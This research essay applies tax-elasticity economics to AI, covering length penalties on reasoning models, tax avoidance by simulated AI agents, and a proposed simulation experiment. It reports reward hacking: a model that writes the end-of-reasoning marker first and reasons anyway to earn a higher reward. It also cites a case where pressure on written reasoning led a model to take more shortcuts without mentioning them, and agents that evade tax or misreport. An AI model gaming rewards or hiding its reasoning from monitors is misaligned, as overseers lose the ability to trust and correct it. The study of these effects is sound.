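The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employee divides her effort between several tasks, but her employer can measure her performance on only some of them. If more work on one task makes work on the others more burdensome, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may teach less of what the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well.

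A penalty reverses the direction and pushes effort out of the measured activity. Suppose a model can reason in m tokens that count towards the charge and u tokens that don't, and both are equally useful. Its reward is

Acc(m + u) − λ·m.

At any charge above zero, the model does best by moving all its reasoning into the uncounted tokens. The tax base then falls to zero, but the total amount of reasoning stays the same. If the uncounted tokens are less useful, the model may keep some reasoning in the counted ones, and its accuracy may fall.

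### What length charges did to reasoning models

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) penalized length only in correct answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 − α·f, where f rises from 0 to 1 with the answer's length relative to the model's other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer earned nothing. They trained two small reasoning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for 100 steps on mathematics problems.

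Lee and colleagues compared several charges on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model over 1,200 training steps. One was linear and deducted 0.3 points for every 8,192 tokens of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. Their own method charged only correct answers. It raised the rate by 2 percent a step while accuracy held up and cut it by 5 percent a step when accuracy dropped too far.

| Experiment | Test | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Accuracy lost |
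|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | MATH | 4,000 | 2,800 | About 1 point |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | AIME 2024 | 14,000 | 9,000 | About 2 points |
| Lee and colleagues, linear charge, step 400 | MATH-500 | 5,553 | 3,279 | 2 points |
| Lee and colleagues, linear charge, step 1,200 | MATH-500 | 5,553 | 561 | 20.8 points |
| Lee and colleagues, adjustable charge, step 1,200 | MATH-500 | 5,553 | 2,134 | 0.4 points |

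Under the linear charge, the model at first used fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy, but then its reasoning became too short to solve the problems. Its accuracy fell from 30 percent to zero on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. When the charge also applies to the tokens in wrong answers, a model that can't solve a problem loses less by giving up quickly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also describes a reward that charges only correct answers, and warns that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance.

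The training algorithm can make the size of the charge almost irrelevant. In the method Lee and colleagues used, the algorithm compares a group of answers to the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by the standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only because of the length charge. Multiplying the charge by ten then makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times larger, so the model gets the same push towards shorter answers. Arora and Zanette found the same problem when every answer is correct. If the rewards are evenly spread, the shortest answer gets a score of √3 whatever the value of α, which sets the size of the charge. They left out the division for this reason. If the division is kept, a study that varied only the tax rate could find an elasticity of zero even though introducing the tax had greatly changed behaviour.

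Lee and colleagues tried three penalties on wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, alongside a fixed bonus for short correct answers. After 1,200 steps the average lengths were 901, 991 and 1,453 tokens, so answers were longest under the largest penalty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they report one run for each weight, and length also collapsed, to 591 tokens, in one of the two runs with no penalty on wrong answers. The formula they print for this test also contradicts their description, because it penalizes shorter wrong answers more.

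A hard limit on length can work better than a penalty on every token. *DLER* (2025) gave no reward to answers beyond a fixed length and, with other changes to training, shortened reasoning by up to 70 percent without losing accuracy. A limit does not directly reward shortening an answer that already fits.

The response also depends on the model. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a length penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers much more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. An elasticity measured on today's models might therefore not hold for more capable ones, even if developers kept the same reward.

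### A rough conversion into elasticities

Saez's elasticity compares the tax base with the share that the taxpayer keeps, so a length charge needs some conversion. With α at 0.2, Arora and Zanette's model used 22 percent fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than with α at zero, and 77 percent fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. If 1 − α is the share of the reward the model keeps, that share fell from 1 to 0.8. The elasticities are then

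ln(0.78)/ln(0.8) ≈ 1.1 for AIME, and ln(0.23)/ln(0.8) ≈ 6.6 for GSM8K.

Both elasticities are far above the 0.12 to 0.40 that Saez and colleagues consider most likely for people, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Only the longest answers lose the full 20 percent. An answer of average length loses 10 percent, and using that figure raises the elasticities to about 2.4 and 14. The charge also depends on how long an answer is relative to the model's other answers. If all of them became half as long, the charge would stay the same, whereas a normal tax bill would halve if taxable income did. Training can therefore keep pushing towards shorter answers without reducing the average charge.

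The same value of α produced results that differed sixfold between the two tests. This gap fits the condition for the best length, since extra reasoning probably adds little on grade-school problems. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' adjustable charge cut tokens by 79 percent on the easiest problems in MATH-500 and by 53 percent on the hardest, where accuracy also fell by 3.8 points. An average elasticity would therefore depend on the mix of problems.

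The elasticity would also depend on when in training someone measured it. Under Lee and colleagues' linear charge, an answer of the original average length was charged about a fifth of the point awarded for being correct. The same conversion gives an elasticity of about 2.3 at step 400 and 10 at step 1,200, at an unchanged tax rate. The charge didn't cause all of the reduction in length, because training with no length charge also cut tokens by 26 percent by step 1,000.

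### Reasoning that moved to where it was not charged

Lee and colleagues' linear charge applied only to the reasoning stage, so the model could have moved its working into the final answer. The model doesn't seem to have moved much, because the count of 561 tokens includes both the reasoning and the answer. The loss of accuracy also suggests that the model reasoned less overall.

Other models did move their reasoning. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied models that learn to choose between reasoning first and answering directly. Training gives a correct direct answer a larger reward, which amounts to a tax on reasoning. But the training program counts an answer as direct whenever its first token is the marker that ends the reasoning stage, whatever follows. One model, AutoThink, learned to write the marker first and then reason anyway. After the first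 stage of its training, its supposedly direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for the answers that counted as reasoning.

If half of a model's answers changed category and these averages stayed the same, the number of taxed answers would fall by 50 percent but the number of tokens would fall by only about 5 percent. Most of the measured response would be relabelling, similar to American companies moving profits between tax bases in 1986 without changing their business. However, the two averages may cover different questions, so they don't show how much reasoning remained in any one answer.

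Gan and colleagues reduced this avoidance by also checking the length of direct answers, which in tax terms broadened the base. For each question, they set the limit for a direct answer at twice the average length of the final solution in the model's reasoned answers. A correct direct answer within the limit earned 2 points and a correct reasoned answer earned 1, but any direct answer over the limit lost 2 points. Hidden reasoning then appeared in fewer than 10 percent of direct answers on every test. The models also used about half as many tokens as before and were more accurate.

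The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, describes a different way to catch reasoning on tasks that shouldn't need it. On these tasks, training reduces the reward for correct answers that contain words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", and the reduction grows with the number of these words. A model can avoid this penalty by reasoning less or by leaving out the words. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61 percent rarer, but the share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

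## How would the reallocation appear in a simulation, and how could it be measured?

When reported income falls, a tax office can rarely find out where the rest went, but a researcher running a simulation can, because the simulation logs everything its agents do, including what the tax doesn't reach. The tax bill alone isn't enough to identify evasion. Mi and colleagues inferred tax evasion in TaxAI because households trained with one algorithm paid less tax on average than households that acted at random or used an older optimisation method. But the trained households also worked and consumed less, and either change can lower a tax bill without evasion.

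### The trace of each response

| Response | What happens in the simulation | Statistic that reveals it | Statistic that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less work | Agents produce less | Total output, taxed and untaxed | Tax paid |
| Relabelled income | Taxed income falls and untaxed income rises | Taxed and untaxed income, counted separately | Total output |
| Income moved between years | Busy years alternate with lean ones | Tax on each year's income, compared with tax on the average | Total income over all years |
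| Bunching | Agents gather at or just below a threshold | Number of agents at each income | Average income |
| Splitting | One agent becomes several smaller ones | Number of agents per owner | Total income of each owner |
| Barter | Goods change hands without money | Quantities exchanged and used | Money received |
| Misreporting | Agents report less than they earn | Actual income minus reported income | Reported income |

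Splitting is much easier for AI agents than for people. A person can't become two taxpayers to stay under a threshold, but an owner can run two copies of a program. Suppose the tax is 20 percent on the first 100 coins and 40 percent on anything above that. An agent that earns 200 coins owes 60. Two copies that earn 100 each owe 40 between them, so the owner saves 20 coins without producing any less. In general, splitting an income of z equally among n agents saves

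T(z) − n·T(z/n),

minus whatever the extra copies cost to run. The saving is positive when marginal rates rise with income, whereas alternating between high and low incomes pays when rates fall. A planner that removes one incentive may therefore create the other, unless it sets a flat rate.

The tax in the AI Economist is anonymous, meaning its rates depend only on an agent's income. If those agents could copy themselves, each copy would count as a new taxpayer and collect its own share of the revenue. A researcher who tracked income per agent would see it halve and might conclude that agents had stopped working. If every owner in the example split an agent that earned 200 coins, no agent would be left above the threshold, and there would be no top tail from which to measure the Pareto parameter. To avoid these mistakes, the simulation has to record who owns each agent.

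Agents can avoid a sales tax by bartering. Suppose one agent writes code for another, which translates documents in return. If each charged the other 100 coins, a 10 percent sales tax would collect 20 coins. If they swap the work directly, the tax collects nothing, although both jobs still get done. The money records look the same as if the two agents had stopped working for each other, so the researcher needs to count completed jobs.

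Misreporting is the hardest response to measure in real life but the easiest in a simulation, because the simulation records every agent's true income. Lazebnik and Shami (2025), in *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence Using Dual Large Language Model and Deep Reinforcement*, measured it as unreported transactions divided by the whole economy. In their simulation, a language model suggests how much tax an agent should pay, and a program trained by reinforcement learning makes the final choice. Lazebnik and Shami never told the agents that evasion was possible.

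The agents' personalities came from tweets, which had a very large effect on whether they evaded tax. In one test there were no audits, and each dollar of tax bought public services that the agent valued at exactly a dollar, so it had no financial reason to prefer paying or evading. Over 1,000 runs, an agent given tweets about obeying the law evaded at least once in 0.9 percent of runs, compared with 3.3 percent for randomly chosen tweets and 98.4 percent for tweets that encouraged tax evasion. The simulation can measure exactly how much agents hide, but in this test the amount depended mostly on the text that the researchers supplied.

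### Counting taxpayers at a threshold

Most estimates of the elasticity compare incomes before and after a tax change. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, instead used a single tax schedule and counted the taxpayers at kinks, the incomes where the marginal rate rises.

Suppose the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent at an income of 100 coins, and e is 0.25. An agent that would earn 105 coins if the rate were 20 percent everywhere would earn about 98 if it were 40 percent everywhere. Under the actual schedule, it earns exactly 100, because keeping 80 percent of each coin makes the work worthwhile up to that point, but keeping 60 percent doesn't make it worthwhile beyond it.

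With τ₀ for the rate below the threshold z₀, τ₁ for the rate above it and r for the ratio (1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ₁), the agents that stop at z₀ are those that would have earned between

z₀ and z₀·r^e

at the lower rate. In the example r is 0.8/0.6, and r^0.25 is about 1.075, so everyone who would have earned between 100 and about 107 coins gathers at 100. Agents that would have earned more than that reduce their incomes by about 7 percent but stay above the threshold.

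A higher elasticity widens the range and makes the cluster larger, so an economist can work backwards from the size of the cluster. If X extra taxpayers gather at the threshold, and without the kink there would have been h taxpayers per coin of income just above it, then

e = ln(1 + X/(h·z₀))/ln r.

With 10 agents per coin and 75 extra agents at the threshold, the formula gives 0.25. Saez's version doesn't assume that h is constant. It uses the density just below the threshold, h₋, and just above it, h₊, and assumes that the underlying distribution follows a straight line in between:

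X = (z₀/2)·(h₋ + h₊·r^(−e))·(r^e − 1).

The factor r^(−e) corrects for the higher tax, which has squeezed the incomes above the threshold closer together.

In American tax returns, Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching where income tax first becomes due, but none at any other kink. He showed that a simple model of evasion could account for the results, since self-employed people can more easily adjust what they report. Bunching therefore measures how reported income responds but doesn't show whether anyone worked less. A simulation can show this directly. Agents at the threshold who produced 100 coins' worth of goods worked less, while those who produced 107 and reported 100 moved or hid the other 7.

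### What the size of the cluster leaves open

The calculation requires an estimate of how many taxpayers would have been just above the threshold without the kink. Nobody can observe this number, because those taxpayers are now at the threshold. The 75 agents in the example imply an elasticity of 0.25 if there would have been 10 agents per coin, 0.13 if there would have been 20, and 0.49 if there would have been 5. A large cluster can therefore mean that people respond strongly to tax, or that many of them wanted to earn about that much anyway.

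Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that this problem can't be solved with data from a single schedule of rising rates, because for any positive elasticity, some distribution of preferences produces exactly the observed incomes. A smaller kink doesn't help. Saez had argued that any smooth distribution looks like a straight line over a narrow enough range, but Blomquist and colleagues reply that the width of the range depends on the elasticity, which the economist is trying to find.

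Blomquist and colleagues also reworked one of Saez's examples, married American couples in the 1960s, at a point where the marginal rate rose from zero to about 16 percent. Real taxpayers gather near a kink rather than exactly on it, so the economist has to choose how wide a band of incomes to count as the cluster. Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.088 with a band of $1,000 on either side of the kink, and 0.390 with a band of $4,000 on either side. Blomquist and colleagues then replaced the straight-line assumption with a weaker one, that the density within the band stays between its values at the two edges. Under that assumption, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144 with the narrow band, and from 0 to 1.516 with the wide one.

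How much this matters varies between groups of taxpayers. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, found that estimates for self-employed, unmarried Americans hardly depended on the assumptions. For self-employed married people, the straight-line method gave 0.77, a method that used other information about the taxpayers gave 0.55, and a limit on how steep the distribution could be gave a minimum of 0.48. They calculate that the difference between 0.77 and 0.48 changes the best top tax rate by 11 percentage points. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, finding in Norwegian data on the self-employed that even weak assumptions often leave only a narrow range of possible elasticities. Bunching is therefore still useful despite the objection, but it needs support from some other source of information.

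In a simulation, that information is easy to get. Blomquist and colleagues note that an economist can identify the elasticity by changing the tax schedule while the distribution of preferences stays the same. A government can't hold people's preferences fixed, but a researcher can keep every agent's skill and reward function and retrain the population with a 20 percent rate at every income. The missing h is the number of agents per coin of income just above 100 in the retrained population. The researcher can also move the threshold to 90 or 110 coins and check that the cluster moves with it.

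Learning agents would still produce a messier cluster than the theory predicts. In the AI Economist, an agent that earns 30 coins a house and does nothing else can earn 90 or 120 coins but not 100. Agents also choose partly at random during training. The simulations in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* suggest that when such frictions spread a cluster out, the usual methods may underestimate the elasticity and make the estimate look more precise than it is. Four agents are also too few to form a cluster.

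### Jumps in total tax

Economists call a tax threshold a notch when crossing it makes the whole bill jump, not just the rate on the next coin. Representative Salinas's proposed electricity charge has a notch at 1 megawatt of capacity. A data centre with exactly that capacity would pay nothing, while one slightly larger, running at full power all year, would owe about $87,600.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) extended the bunching method to these jumps, using Pakistani tax records. Suppose agents pay 20 percent on all income, plus a fixed charge of 4 coins once they earn more than 100. An agent that earns 103 coins keeps 78.4, less than the 80 it would keep from earning 100. Any income between 100 and 105 leaves the agent with less money for more work, so no agent should choose it, whatever the elasticity. Some agents that would have earned more than 105 without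 the charge also drop to 100, because the extra money isn't worth the effort. With the preferences used in the earlier example, the range of incomes that no agent chooses ends at about 112 coins if e is 0.1, 119 if e is 0.25 and 126 if e is 0.5.

The researcher can therefore calculate the elasticity from the far edge of the gap without knowing anything about the distribution of incomes, as Bertanha and colleagues prove. Blomquist and colleagues accept the proof but think it has little practical use. It depends on the exact form of the utility function, and real income data generally have no clean gap. The method suits a simulation better, because the researcher writes the utility function.

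*Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the published version of Kleven and Waseem's work, uses the number of people who remain in a range like the one from 100 to 105 coins to measure how many fail to adjust. If the range still holds 30 percent of the taxpayers it would hold without the notch, about 30 percent aren't responding, and the observed bunching is divided by 0.7 to estimate how much there would be if everyone could adjust freely. With learning agents, the same count shows whether training has finished, because an agent that keeps earning 103 coins hasn't yet learned the tax schedule.

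A threshold can also help separate responses if the tax base changes there. In *Production vs Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues studied a Pakistani rule that taxes firms on either profits or turnover, whichever gives the larger bill. A firm can lower a tax on profits by exaggerating its costs, but not a tax on turnover, so the incentive to exaggerate disappears where the base switches to turnover.

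The token tax in H.R. 10044 has a similar structure, because its base switches from revenue to tokens when a company's tokens are worth 1.5 times its revenue. A company above that ratio gains from cutting or underreporting tokens until it reaches 1.5. A company below it gains from reporting less revenue, but not from reporting fewer tokens. If companies clustered at 1.5, that would show they were adjusting at least one of the two bases in response to the tax.

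### The same work with different elasticities

A small model shows how far a cheap untaxed channel can change the measured elasticity. Let an agent produce y, move an amount s to an untaxed channel and report the rest, z = y − s. Moving s costs s²/(2k), so each further coin costs more to move than the last, and a higher k means cheaper shifting. The effort of producing y costs y⁵/5, which gives a work elasticity of 0.25. At a tax rate of τ, the agent chooses y and s to maximise

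(1 − τ)·(y − s) + s − s²/(2k) − y⁵/5.

Moving one more coin saves τ in tax and costs s/k, so the agent moves coins until s = kτ. Producing one more unit brings in 1 − τ after tax and costs y⁴ in effort, so y = (1 − τ)^0.25. The tax base is therefore

z = (1 − τ)^0.25 − kτ,

and its elasticity with respect to the net-of-tax rate is

(0.25·(1 − τ)^0.25 + k·(1 − τ))/((1 − τ)^0.25 − kτ).

At a 40 percent tax, the agent produces 0.88 units whatever the value of k. If k is 0.2, it moves 0.08 units and the elasticity of the tax base is about 0.42. If k is 1, it moves 0.40 units and the elasticity is 1.71. The agent's willingness to work is the same in both cases.

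| Tax rate | Output | Base, k = 0.2 | Elasticity, k = 0.2 | Base, k = 1 | Elasticity, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.906 | 0.44 | 0.746 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.42 | 0.480 | 1.71 |
| 60% | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 3.07 |
| 70% | 0.740 | 0.600 | 0.41 | 0.040 | 12.10 |

When shifting income is expensive, the elasticity hardly changes with the tax rate, so one number describes the agent well. When shifting is cheap, the elasticity rises steeply with the tax rate because the same shift is a larger percentage of a smaller tax base. With k at 1, the elasticity grows without limit as the tax rate approaches about 72 percent, where the base reaches zero. Above that rate, the elasticity is undefined because a percentage change from zero is undefined. The agent still produces about 0.72 units, but because it reports no income, raising the tax further doesn't affect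 its output. With k at 0.2, the base doesn't reach zero until the tax rate is about 99.8 percent.

The flat rate that raises the most revenue is 80 percent with no untaxed channel, 71 percent when k is 0.2, and 38 percent when k is 1.

### A proposed test

No published study appears to have varied both the tax rate and the cost of using an untaxed channel while agents retrained. Zheng and colleagues trained agents under a range of flat taxes, but those agents could keep income out of the tax base only by leaving wood and stone unsold. The workers in *LLM Economist* could change only their hours. Lazebnik and Shami's agents could underreport their income, but each agent's income was fixed and the tax rules never changed during a run, so the simulation could not test whether agents would rather work less than underreport.

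An experiment could fill this gap by comparing four groups of agents with the preferences in the model above. This design is a proposal, so the table shows the model's predictions rather than results.

| Group | Training | Untaxed channel | Elasticity measured between 10% and 30% | Base at 60% if that elasticity holds | Base at 60% in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | At 20% only | Closed | 0 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
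| Closed | At every rate | Closed | 0.25 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Costly shifting | At every rate | Open, k = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.669 | 0.675 |
| Cheap shifting | At every rate | Open, k = 1 | 1.40 | 0.281 | 0.195 |

The researcher would train agents at flat rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, estimate each group's elasticity, and write down the predicted tax base at 50, 60 and 70 percent before training any agents at those rates. Flat rates remove the incentives to split income, bunch it or move it between years, so agents can respond only by changing how much they work or shifting income. The simulation would log output, shifted income and reported income separately. The first version should use agents that don't trade, because we then know the right answers. A second version could add a market, where one agent's response to tax changes another's income.

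The frozen group learns under a 20 percent tax and then faces the other rates without further training. The zero in the table assumes that its behaviour doesn't depend on the posted rate. This group resembles an AI agent that a company has already deployed, while the other groups show what happens after the next round of training. Evans and Zeng's ADAGE is a general framework for simulations in which agents adapt again whenever the policy changes. Comparing frozen and retrained agents would show how much that adaptation matters for a tax.

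The experiment would take little computing time. Ponse and colleagues can train 100 agents in about 13 minutes. Three retrained groups at six tax rates, with 20 repetitions of each combination, would require 360 runs, or about 78 hours if the extra channel doesn't slow training down.

Those repetitions would be more informative if every group used the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a version of TaxAI with and without a universal basic income. Across 44 runs, the estimated change in the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Comparing runs with the same seed narrowed the interval to between −0.052 and −0.027.

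The gain from pairing runs by seed depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two policies under the same seed. When both policies' results vary about equally, paired runs are as precise as roughly 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, or ten times as many if ρ is 0.9. In Sharma's simulations, ρ ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. It could be lower when agents learn to use a new channel, and if it were negative, pairing would make the estimates less precise.

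### Which results would count against Saez?

The closed group should come first, because if its elasticity isn't close to 0.25, the agents haven't learned to maximise their reward, and the other groups provide little evidence about tax theory.

A researcher cannot test the top-rate formula by finding the flat rate that raises the most revenue and checking whether it equals 1/(1 + e), as the formula implies when a is 1. The two are equal by arithmetic for any tax base that changes smoothly. Revenue is the rate times the base, so at its peak a small rise in the rate must lower the base by exactly the offsetting percentage. The formula can fail only when someone uses an elasticity measured at one tax rate, or under one set of rules, to choose a different rate or set of rules, so the experiment has to test those predictions.

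In the group that can shift income easily, the simple prediction should fail even if the agents behave perfectly. The elasticity measured at low rates predicts a base of 0.281 at a 60 percent tax, 44 percent above the model's 0.195. This failure would show that the total elasticity predicts poorly at tax rates far from those where it was measured when shifting is easy. It would not refute Saez's derivation, which requires the elasticity at the best rate.

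A fairer prediction estimates the two responses separately, taking the work elasticity from the closed group and k from the amounts shifted at low rates. Together they predict a base of 0.795 − 0.600, or 0.195. The Saez approach, extended to include shifting, would have strong support if this prediction came within a margin chosen in advance, say 5 percent of the base, and if output at each tax rate were the same whether the channel was open or closed. At 70 percent, where the cheap-shifting base is only 0.040, the margin would have to be an absolute amount. The cheap-shifting group should also move five times as much income as the costly-shifting group. As a further check, taxing both channels equally should return the elasticity to 0.25, even with k at 1.

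Several results would count against the approach. If opening the channel changed how much agents produced at rates where they still reported some income, work and shifting would not be separate responses, and an elasticity measured in the closed group would not predict how the open groups behave. If agents moved nothing at 30 percent and everything at 50, despite the rising cost of moving each coin, no elasticity measured at low rates could have predicted the jump. The approach would also fail if the tax base at a given rate depended on the rates the agents had trained under before, because the elasticity would then reflect their training history as much as their preferences.

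The results might also differ between seeds. Sharma suggests that training in TaxAI settles into one of a few distinct patterns of taxes and behaviour, and that the seed largely determines which one. If half the runs in the proposed test learned to shift income and half did not, the average elasticity would describe neither group, so the researcher should report every run and not only the mean.

A success would generalise only to a limited extent, because the rising cost of shifting favours the theory. With a constant fee for each coin moved, the model would predict the all-or-nothing shifting described earlier. Many ways of moving AI activity, such as sending requests to a foreign server, may have a roughly constant cost per unit. A second experiment with a constant fee would show whether trained agents switch abruptly or whether imperfect learning smooths their response enough for an elasticity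 to be useful.

If the simulation used language models instead of agents trained from scratch, the measured elasticity could depend on the prompt. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models switched almost completely to whichever kind the rule rewarded. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest payoff. A model might therefore appear to have a very high shifting elasticity when given a table of after-tax payoffs, but shift little when given only the tax rules. The test would need both kinds of prompt, as well as a group trained on the reward itself.
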